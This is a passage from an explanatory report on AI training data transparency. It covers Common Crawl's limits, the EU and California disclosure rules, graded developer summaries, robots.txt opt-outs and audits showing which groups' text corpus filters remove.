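Common Crawl's archive covers a very small part of the web, according to the crawl engineer, who told Baack that the common description of it as a copy of the internet was "absolutely not true". The quota is one reason. About half the addresses in each monthly crawl also appeared in an earlier one, partly because sites such as Wikipedia always score well. The crawler takes only some of the articles even from Wikipedia, and it misses pages that appear and vanish between crawls. Facebook has long blocked it, and *The New York Times* now does too. Most of the text is in English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version.

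The engineer nevertheless called the archive "reasonably representative". This claim is hard to assess because both he and the director said they didn't know how big the web is. Two interviews of about 40 minutes each are good evidence of how the crawler works and what its operators believe, but they can't show which communities are underrepresented or by how much.

Common Crawl does well on the first half of the transparency test. Site owners can enter a domain in its public index and see which pages a given crawl captured, as Common Crawl explains in a blog post for people who want AI systems to notice their sites. Owners can tell from the index that a page is missing, but not why. When Baack did his research, Common Crawl had no comparable route for appeals, and he recommended that it create formal ways to request changes to the crawl. The director disliked the idea of removing pages to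 change how a language model behaves, and thought developers should deal with problems when they use the data.

Developers have often relied on other people to decide what is good. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, trained a quality classifier to filter Common Crawl for its dataset Pile-CC. The classifier's examples of good writing came from web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Baack objects that Reddit's users are fairly homogeneous and that some belong to toxic communities. EleutherAI also set the classifier's threshold to produce a dataset of the size it needed, so a page could be rejected even if it would have passed with a larger target.

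EleutherAI described how it chose its training sources. OpenAI published no such description for GPT-4, and Meta published none for Llama 2. Baack reports that leading companies increasingly cited competition as their reason for withholding information about training data.

### What California and the European Union require

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) lists several of these, including how developers acquired the data, whether it contains copyrighted or private material, and how they cleaned or filtered it. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that the act sets no specific penalty or enforcement mechanism.

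xAI sued shortly before the law took effect. As the legal commentator Sokhansanj explains, the company relies on the Fifth Amendment to protect its trade secrets and on the First to argue that California can't make it publish statements about its data. A federal court ruled against the company in March, and xAI appealed. The campaign group CAIDP, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), expected a decision before the end of the year, but the appeal was still open when Orr wrote in late October. The law remains in force in the meantime.

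Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The obligation began on August 2, 2025, but summaries for older models are not due until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the obligation since August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must be public by the day the model goes on the market, in a clearly visible place on the company's website and wherever else the company distributes the model.

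The form's three parts cover general information, data sources and data processing. The sources section covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data (text or images that another AI model generated) and anything else. The rule on crawled websites is the most useful to publishers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it requires developers to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content they took from each. The trade news site PYMNTS reports that the figure is 5% for small and medium-sized companies. If a crawler took pages from ten million domains, a 10% list would have a million entries, which might well include a busy regional newspaper.

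Neither law is much help to a publisher who wants to be included. The EU form's section on data processing has fields for excluding illegal content and content whose owners have reserved their rights, but none for pages that a rule or a quality classifier rejected, which is how most exclusions happen. California's categories cover filtering, but only in summary. Lawmakers were thinking mainly of authors and artists who might want their work kept out of the training data or want to be paid for it.

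Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, wanted to know why the form has some fields and not others, but the reasons are hard to find because officials finished drafting it in private.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic filed

Before the EU's enforcement deadline, developers described their training data in a few sentences of the system card or model card they publish with a new model. Open Future, a European think tank, collected these descriptions for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* and found that none gave nearly as much detail as the EU's form requires.

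The newer filings are longer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) runs to seven pages. These are its main answers about sources:

| Field in the EU form | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens, the highest band |
| Large public datasets | "text from Common Crawl" |
| Commercial licences | Neither "yes" nor "no" but "other": broad partnerships, with no partner named |
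| Private datasets from third parties | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawler | GPTBot |
| Period of collection | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Most relevant domains crawled | Categories such as academic repositories, government resources, "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals" |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files |

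An editor who reads all seven pages still won't know whether the pool story is in the training data. The newspaper might count as a general-interest site or a regional portal, but OpenAI names no domains. It also doesn't say which of Common Crawl's many releases it used, so the editor can't use the public index to narrow the question down. The collection period begins more than two years before OpenAI existed, so the earliest material presumably came from someone else's crawl, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in the entry.

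OpenAI writes that it filtered crawled pages "for quality and safety" without defining quality or describing how it measured it. It also excludes data from certain websites using the US Trade Representative's public list of notorious piracy markets, the only source list the document names. OpenAI calls the list a "signal", so a listed site may not always be excluded. The company also says its crawler is designed to respect robots.txt. The document provides links for ChatGPT users who want to control their own data, but no procedure for a publisher who thinks OpenAI wrongly left a site out.

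Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the purpose of the company's crawler, ClaudeBot, as collecting content that "could potentially contribute to the model's training". Anthropic says its private datasets cover "diverse domains and content types", which could describe almost any large collection.

The California filings are similarly general. According to Orr, OpenAI lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic say their data may contain personal information, and that Anthropic describes its use of public content as "standard industry practice". Goodwin attributes the vagueness to the difficulty of checking who holds the rights to material from public sources. That difficulty may explain why a company won't vouch for the copyright status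 of billions of pages, but not why it can't list the domains its own crawler visited.

Lawsuits are a more likely explanation. Orr points out that copyright litigation gives developers a reason to disclose as little as possible, since publishing a list of domains would identify potential plaintiffs. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of its users' comments.

### Eighty summaries, graded

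The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the quality assessment's authors work, has been collecting the EU summaries. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for them on search engines, company websites and model pages, and found four, plus a Microsoft document that looked like one. None of the four came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count a few days after enforcement began. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the lab thought needed a summary but lacked one.

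The researchers grade each summary twice. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, while usefulness covers whether people affected could find it, understand it and act on it. They had graded 64 of the 80 by December. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
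| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
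| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The grades come from a checklist of 242 items. Each item earns a full point, half a point or nothing, and the researchers weighted the items by how important they thought each one was. In the original study, one researcher scored each document and a second checked the scores with the first, so their agreement isn't evidence that independent graders would agree. The researchers also counted optional fields as compulsory, so a company can lose marks without breaking the law. Small differences between grades therefore mean little, but the gap between Apertus and GPT-6 Astra is large, and anyone can check it by reading the two documents.

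A good grade also doesn't mean a developer chose good sources. Bria AI, which makes image models, did well partly because it trains only on licensed data, which the form has few questions about.

In August, none of the developers had named the specific websites they crawled. The lab also found many smaller faults. Mistral didn't identify its crawler, so website owners couldn't tell when Mistral was taking pages or block it by name. Google covered whole families of models with a single document. Few developers described what they would do with their copy of a public dataset if the dataset was later taken down. In its document for Phi-4, Microsoft filled in the field on whether it had used public data with a statement that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

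Finding the summaries took a lot of work. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation, and the researchers found several others by accident.

### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in such matters. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that hadn't published a summary. Companies that ignore repeated requests risk a fine, and the Commission can fine companies that break the rules themselves up to 3% of annual turnover.

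Enforcement seems to have increased the number of summaries more than their quality. In early August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the lab could find a summary. By December, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published them too. OpenAI filed its summary for GPT-6 Astra a month after enforcement began, but the lab gave it the same grades as the one for GPT-5.2. The Commission may still decide that a list of categories doesn't count as a list of domains, but it would then have to reject many of the summaries now online.

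Mätzler also mentions that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool. An author could presumably use it to report a missing or empty summary, an option the companies' own documents don't offer. But the Act gives no publisher a right to be in a training corpus, so the tool isn't an appeal in DOAJ's or Clarivate's sense.

Orr doubts that longer summaries would help much, because a list of contents doesn't explain why a source is there or how anyone could contest it. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions and afterwards describe them as a tidy sequence of steps, which hides where they could have chosen differently. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), from researchers at Stanford, compares the laws to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

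Orr is right that a list isn't an explanation, and the DOAJ records show how much more people can learn when staff write down a reason for each rejection. But a plain list of domains would still be a big improvement. Unlike an entry such as "region-specific portals", it would let a publisher find out whether its site was included, and let a researcher check whether newspapers of similar quality in Poland and Portugal were equally likely to be included.

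### The Surge AI spreadsheet

In July 2025, Business Insider obtained a list of sources used to train a leading model. Surge AI, a company that hires contract workers to produce and label training data, had left the spreadsheet open to the public. According to *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025), on infoDOCKET, the spreadsheet listed which websites workers should use and which they should avoid when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Fine-tuning is a later stage of training, in which examples and ratings from people shape how a model answers.

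The permitted list had more than 120 sites, including Bloomberg, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Cambridge University Press, the US National Archives and ten American universities, among them Harvard and Yale. The other list, headed "Not Approved", included *The New York Times* and Reddit.

Quality alone can't explain the split, since few people would reject *The New York Times* as a source while accepting any financial news site. Surge AI may have been worried about lawsuits, as both the *Times* and Reddit have gone to court over AI training. If so, it was inconsistent, because many of the permitted sites also restrict copying, and the Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic covering this use.

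Anthropic said it hadn't known about the spreadsheet. A spokesperson said that a vendor had created it "without our involvement", a statement that beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* also carries. Surge AI declined to comment on that point. If Anthropic's account is accurate, someone at a contractor decided that workers training Anthropic's model shouldn't use *The New York Times*, and Anthropic didn't know. The newspaper would have had to ask the contractor about the decision, not Anthropic.

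The spreadsheet doesn't show how much difference the lists made. Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, and a source that Surge AI's workers had to avoid could still have been in the web pages from which the model first learned. The spreadsheet also doesn't show whether other contractors had similar lists, and the EU's form probably wouldn't reveal them. OpenAI writes under "other sources" that it and its vendors create data for GPT-6 Astra, sometimes with experienced professionals, but it doesn't name the vendors or describe any instructions about which sources they may consult.

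### Developers who name their sources

Some developers publish their choices. The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field of the EU form for Apertus, its family of open models, marking those that didn't apply. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend the completed form as an example for other developers. They also wrote to the four developers whose labelled summaries they had assessed, and only the Apertus team replied. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, scored almost full marks for describing the public datasets in SmolLM3, although it left out a field on synthetic data.

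These developers have less to lose than OpenAI because most of their material comes from datasets that are already public, and fewer people have a reason to sue them. But size and money don't fully explain the difference. NVIDIA is one of the largest companies in the world, and its summary for the Nemotron models got better grades than those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

An open project can't always disclose everything its model learned from. SpeakLeash, a Polish collaboration, made Bielik by fine-tuning a model from Mistral, so Bielik also learned from whatever Mistral had chosen, and Mistral's summaries get a C. SpeakLeash used an optional field to explain that it had concentrated on Polish and EU legal and administrative text and had added the Wikipedias in Silesian and Kashubian, two small languages of Poland. A filter for English would have removed all three kinds of text. SpeakLeash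 lost marks for sending readers to research papers for its list of datasets.

BigScience, a year-long workshop that started in 2021, set out to build a multilingual model more openly than the big companies did. Its researchers wanted to choose their sources carefully, but they still included a filtered version of Common Crawl in their training corpus, ROOTS. Baack quotes one of their reasons, which was that leaving it out would be "too much of a departure and risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. As a result, Common Crawl's ranking partly determined what went into ROOTS.

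Baack would like to see organisations dedicated to filtering Common Crawl. The people who build the popular filtered versions now do so to train a model, and they don't revise their filters when someone finds a fault. Google's version, C4, drops any page containing a word on a list of obscenities. It stayed in wide use after researchers showed that the list also removed harmless pages from LGBT communities. A permanent organisation could publish its rules, take complaints and release corrected versions, much as a library does with a selection policy and a reconsideration committee. It could restore pages its own filter had wrongly removed, but it couldn't add pages that Common Crawl had never fetched.

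## What website owners can refuse, and what their refusals do to the corpus

Some pages are missing from Common Crawl because their owners told its crawler to stay away. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, distinguishes four uses of a website that an owner can refuse, and each has its own control:

| Use | How an owner refuses | What the refusal does |
|---|---|---|
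| Training a model | A robots.txt rule for each training crawler | Keeps pages out of future training only |
| Search indexing | A robots.txt rule for the search crawler, or a "noindex" tag | Pages drop out as the search company refreshes its index |
| AI answers built from a search index | A setting or tag that the search company provides | Answers stop using and linking to the pages, which can stay in ordinary results |
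| Fetching a page for a user | The web server returns an error | The chatbot can't read the page during that conversation |

Google's AI Overviews, which appear above some search results, draw on pages Google has already indexed. No crawler visits the site when an Overview is generated, so the owner needs a setting rather than a crawler rule to opt out. Chatbots also open pages when a user asks about them, and most of the programs that do this ignore robots.txt, according to Fox.

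Suppose the newspaper with the swimming pool story publishes this robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first two rules ask OpenAI's training crawler and Common Crawl's crawler to fetch nothing. Google-Extended isn't a crawler, so Google's ordinary crawler, Googlebot, keeps fetching the pages, and Google treats the rule as an instruction about how it may use them. The rule covers training Gemini and "grounding", which means giving a model retrieved text to base its answer on. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Google-Extended* that the rule applies to grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers, but not to AI Overviews or AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search. The last rule asks all other crawlers to avoid the drafts folder.

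Under this file, Anthropic's ClaudeBot may take everything except the drafts, because no rule mentions it by name. The file also does not affect captures of the newspaper already in Common Crawl's archive, or any copies of the pool story on an aggregator's site.

A refusal can also block more than the owner intended. Fox warns that blocking Googlebot blocks Brave too, a search engine that Claude uses. At Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, the option to "block" AI training also shuts out the search crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft. Cloudflare has since added a milder option that lets these crawlers in, as Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*. Some owners don't know they are refusing anything, because a hosting company or a colleague in another department set up the block.

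In June 2026, Google started testing a separate switch for AI Overviews and AI Mode with a small group of British site owners. The UK's competition authority had already made such a control mandatory, according to PPC Land. A site that opts out gets no links or visitors from these features, but Google promises in *Search generative AI control* that the site's ranking elsewhere in Search won't suffer. Google also warns that material from other sites may still appear and "may appear similar to yours". If the newspaper opts out, an AI Overview about the pool could cite the aggregator.

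### How many owners refuse

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 websites to see what they permitted AI developers to do. According to Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), the audit found a rise in restrictions aimed at AI and mismatches between sites' stated policies and their technical rules. Their own study tracked news sites using robots.txt files that the Internet Archive saved between September 2023 and May 2025.

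A month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler entirely. That share rose to 50% four months later and nearly 60% by May 2025. The share refusing Common Crawl's crawler rose from 5% to 48%. Some publishers follow the news about crawlers. In July 2024, a month after press reports that the AI search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 sites that had given its crawler partial access withdrew it.

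Other kinds of website refuse less often. Among sites that use Cloudflare, 17% blocked AI training in September 2026 and under 1% refused search (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). Cloudflare's customers differ from the news sites in too many ways for a close comparison. The two Cloudflare figures suggest that most owners who object to training still want search engines to find them.

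### Where refusals get lost

Evidence on whether crawlers obey robots.txt is mixed. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues, who found that the major AI crawlers generally do, and one by Kim and colleagues, who found only moderate compliance. Kim's team traced some of the violations to impostors, programs that use a well-known crawler's name. Both findings could be right, since a website owner reading server logs may attribute an impostor's visits to OpenAI.

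The analytics firm ScalePost tracked more than 50 publishers' sites and counted about a billion requests in 30 days from crawlers belonging to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. A crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages under its rules, so the low share doesn't mean that crawlers ignore the file. They requested it about 1.5 million times, or up to about 1,000 times a day for each site on average, which is often enough to keep up with changes. These figures don't show whether the crawlers obeyed what they read.

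Even when a crawler follows a site's rules, the owner isn't protected from people who reuse the crawler's results. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs drawn from Common Crawl. CommonPool provides the images' web addresses rather than the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images from the original servers. The download software doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or CCBot by default, so it can ignore rules addressed to those crawlers without technically breaking them.

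The researchers sampled English-captioned images and looked at the 50 domains that supplied the most. They matched 1.13 million images to a robots.txt file. For 48% of these images, the site refused GPTBot entirely, and for 28% it refused Common Crawl's crawler. Under 2% came from sites with a general rule refusing every crawler, the only kind of refusal that would clearly apply to an unnamed downloader. Lee and colleagues suspect that many sites refused Common Crawl only after it had archived their pages, but CommonPool still directs downloaders to those sites.

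About 60% of the images from the top 50 domains came from domains whose terms of service prohibit scraping. This figure is a less certain measure of what owners want, because content-delivery or web-hosting companies hosted 46% of the images. Amazon's terms for its servers don't show whether a photographer who stores pictures there would allow scraping. Just as often, a photographer's picture appears on someone else's website, and the photographer can't edit that site's robots.txt.

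Photographers can watermark their pictures instead, but a developer who wanted to respect watermarks would have trouble finding them. Lee and colleagues checked 955 images by hand and found watermarks on 11%. The best of the four detectors they tried missed two fifths of those, and about half the images it flagged had no watermark. The researchers want a single recognised way for owners to express consent, preferably by opting in.

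### One rule for several companies

A shared opt-out arrived on October 30, 2026. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and on the same day Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

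```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name in the first line stands for a use, AI training, and not for any actual crawler. The rule disallows that use on the whole site except the press kit. It puts the name in the field for crawler names because existing software can already read a new name there, whereas Google's software discards robots.txt lines it doesn't recognise and so would ignore a new command. Owners no longer have to look up every company's training crawler and add it to the file.

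The rule doesn't stop a crawler from fetching the page. It only concerns what happens afterwards. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, also notes that a general rule for all crawlers doesn't count as a training preference, so every owner who objects has to add the new lines. The companies differ on when they will start and on what else the rule covers:

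| Company | Start | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | Training only, with a separate preference for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training Gemini, and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training, with its existing crawler rules still in force |
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date | Training |
| Meta | No commitment | None |

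At Google, an owner can't refuse training and still appear in the Gemini app's grounded answers. Microsoft lets owners choose separately for each page, and they can keep a page available to Copilot while refusing the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. But Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on March 1, 2027. Once it detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every page. An owner who converts a few pages as a trial could therefore lose the opt-outs on all the others.

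OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the scheme a "voluntary effort". Kelley's draft has no official standing, and anyone can submit one. Cooper (2026), *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that the IETF receives more than 1,000 individual drafts each year. An IETF working group had already spent almost two years on its own proposals, including Illyes and Thomson (2025), *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, complained that the companies had bypassed the group by backing Kelley's draft before the group could review it. Springer also objected that the draft permits training unless an owner refuses.

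Cooper thinks the support of the largest search and AI companies could make the rule a standard in practice whatever the IETF decides. European rules may also give it some force. Most of the biggest American and European developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, promising to follow machine-readable preferences. Signing the code is voluntary too, but a signatory would find it harder to explain ignoring a rule its competitors follow. Lee and colleagues add that robots.txt is legally enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research.

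Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers' advertising interests, called the new rule "window dressing" because the companies haven't promised to avoid third-party scrapers or Common Crawl. The rule doesn't cover Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, so the pool story could still enter the archive and then a dataset whose builder never checked the newspaper's preference. OpenAI lists Common Crawl among its training sources. For now, an owner who wants to stay out of training needs both the shared rule and a separate rule for CCBot.

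Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only those they have approved, as Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*. Other publishers list the crawlers they refuse. The most restrictive robots.txt files that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found named 54 AI crawlers, but even a list that long would miss new ones. A default block covers new crawlers too, though it may also shut out a university researcher or a small non-profit whose crawler the publisher has never heard of. They would have to ask for access, much as a new journal has to apply to MEDLINE, and the publisher has no duty to reply.

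### Do the better sites refuse more?

If careful publishers refuse and careless ones don't, opt-outs will make the remaining material worse. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested whether publishers divide this way. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to select 3,369 news sites with high marks for accuracy and credibility, and 710 with low marks, many of which promote conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. They compiled the names of 63 AI crawlers and collected the sites' robots.txt files from seven locations around the world.

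Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones entirely refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A lack of staff or technical skill might explain some of the difference, but even among popular misinformation sites, most were open. Of the 14 that ranked in the 10,000 most visited websites and that the researchers could reach, ten did not entirely refuse any AI crawler.

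In May 2025, 48.3% of reputable sites and 3.1% of misinformation sites refused Common Crawl's crawler. If the crawler obeyed every refusal, the ratio of reputable to misinformation sites it visits would fall by almost half. The change in the amount of text could be larger or smaller, because sites differ greatly in size.

Besides refusing a crawler in robots.txt, a website can block it at the server. To measure this, the researchers requested each homepage under a neutral name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Servers blocked ClaudeBot at 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites, so misinformation sites are less open than their robots.txt files suggest. But blocking about a quarter of each group does little to restore the balance between them, unless the reputable sites that block ClaudeBot are mostly ones that had already refused it in robots.txt. That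 overlap seems modest, because 47% of the reputable sites whose servers blocked both Anthropic crawlers also refused both in robots.txt, only slightly more than the share of all reputable sites that refused either one.

The claim that refusals make the corpus worse is still untested. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't examine any training data. Dataset builders remove some bad sites with blocklists and quality classifiers, and old crawls still contain years of articles from newspapers that now refuse. News is also only one kind of source, and Media Bias/Fact Check mostly rates sites in English. The loss is probably most serious for recent events that few outlets cover, because if the only newspaper that reported on an event has refused, filtering out conspiracy sites won't recover its report.

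Licensing could bring some of this material back. OpenAI has signed deals with publishers, and Microsoft pays publishers who contribute to Copilot's answers, according to The Keyword. But a licence for Copilot's answers doesn't necessarily put anything into a training corpus. Developers also have to negotiate deals one by one, which probably favours large publishers over regional newspapers. Outsiders can't easily check how far the deals offset the refusals, because OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra names no licensing partners to compare with the sites that refuse GPTBot. A licence also helps only the company that pays for it. If a newspaper licenses its archive to OpenAI but keeps refusing Common Crawl, developers who rely on open datasets still go without it.

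## Audits of training filters: whose text is removed

Unlike a refusal in robots.txt, a pretraining filter usually removes text without the owner's knowledge, so researchers have audited filters from the outside. They run a filter on text whose authors or subjects they know something about and count what it removes. Most of these audits concern word lists or quality classifiers.

### How a word list decides

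The best-known word list is the one Google used for C4. Software compares each word on a page with the list and drops the whole page if any word matches, regardless of context.

C4 excludes any page that contains even one word from a blocklist created for another purpose. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was first used to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Suppressing a harmless suggestion does very little damage, since the user can still type the word, but a corpus that applies the same list loses the whole page.

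### How a quality classifier decides

A quality classifier learns from examples instead of a list. The filter for GPT-3 worked roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's researchers collected text they considered good: Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted.
2. They took a random sample of Common Crawl as the contrast.
3. A program learned a weight for each word or short phrase, positive if it was typical of the good text and negative if it was typical of the random pages.
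4. The program scored every other page with these weights, and the score determined the page's chance of inclusion.

The score comes from a standard formula, logistic regression:

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ measures how much the page uses phrase i, wᵢ is that phrase's weight, and b is a constant. The result is between 0 and 1. The formula does not measure whether the page is true.

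The main value judgement is the choice of good examples. The second step involves another, because it uses random web pages as examples of poor writing, although some of them are excellent. Developers also have to decide how harshly to treat pages that score low.

Newer classifiers often learn from grades instead. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model graded pages for educational value and a small classifier learned to imitate the grades, according to Xu and colleagues. The value judgement is then made in the instructions given to the language model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows *Olmo 3* in using quality tiers instead of a single cut-off. Its classifier was trained on several hundred thousand labelled documents.

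### What the C4 list removed

C4 comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Filtering out pages that contained words on a banned list cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million. Dodge's team took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used software to group them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics.

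Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. Most of the others were presumably pages the list was meant to catch, but it also removed much ordinary writing on the subject.

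The word list removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned. The classifier was trained on 60 million tweets matched by location to American census data.

Those labels are less reliable than they look. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English to check pages the same classifier had picked out of C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of pages that the classifier had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those it had given more than 90%. Many pages were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% may therefore partly reflect the removal of spam pages about rap music. But when the pages were checked with a separate tool that detects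 grammar instead of vocabulary (such as "he running" for "he is running"), every feature tested was rarer after the word list had been applied, so the difference probably isn't only due to spam.

These removal rates have the same weakness as DOAJ's country ratios, since nobody established how many of each group's pages deserved to go.

### Which school newspapers sounded like quality

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish 240 million words of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts from 240 million words of Common Crawl, which it did with 92% accuracy. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could match to local data on income, education and population.

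Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places got higher scores, but each effect was small when the researchers held the others constant. A newspaper's average score rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local home values, quadrupling of the school's size, or 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

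Students' choice of topic mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points, while doubling an article's length raised it by nine.

The researchers also compared the filter's scores with human judgments of quality. The filter scored articles from factually unreliable news outlets about the same as those from reliable ones. It gave higher scores to Pulitzer-winning non-fiction than to Pulitzer-winning poetry or plays. Its scores for English exam essays were related far more closely to the question than to the examiner's mark.

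School newspapers are a narrow test because these all used the same website template, and teenagers write differently from most people whose pages are in Common Crawl. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered much more of the web in *AboutMe*. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's occupation, interests and location where they could, and ran ten filters on another page from each site.

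Four of the filters differed only in their examples of good text. When those examples were the GPT-3 mixture, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. With Wikipedia alone, it removed 20%. Keeping only the top 10% under a classifier trained on Reddit's links kept 43% of game developers' pages, whereas the Wikipedia classifier gave high scores to pages by sopranos and composers. News sites scored well whenever the good examples included pages that Reddit or Wikipedia linked to. Such a filter might therefore keep the pool story and remove a home inspector's careful page on finding damp.

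Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to score higher than individuals because they have professional editors, but nearly all the filters scored individuals higher. The study found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores. Language filters did treat regions differently. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe, partly because it misclassified foreign names as foreign text and partly because many of the pages were bilingual.

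### What later corpora changed

Some dataset builders moved away from C4's rules. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes filtering that began with web addresses instead of text. It blocked 4.6 million domains and scored the words in each address by severity. FineWeb's makers replaced C4's requirement that lines end in punctuation, a rule that removed about 30% of the text. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German corpus, describes C4's word list as optional. *FLUX* reports using a bad-words filter in two trial versions of its pipeline but not in the final one.

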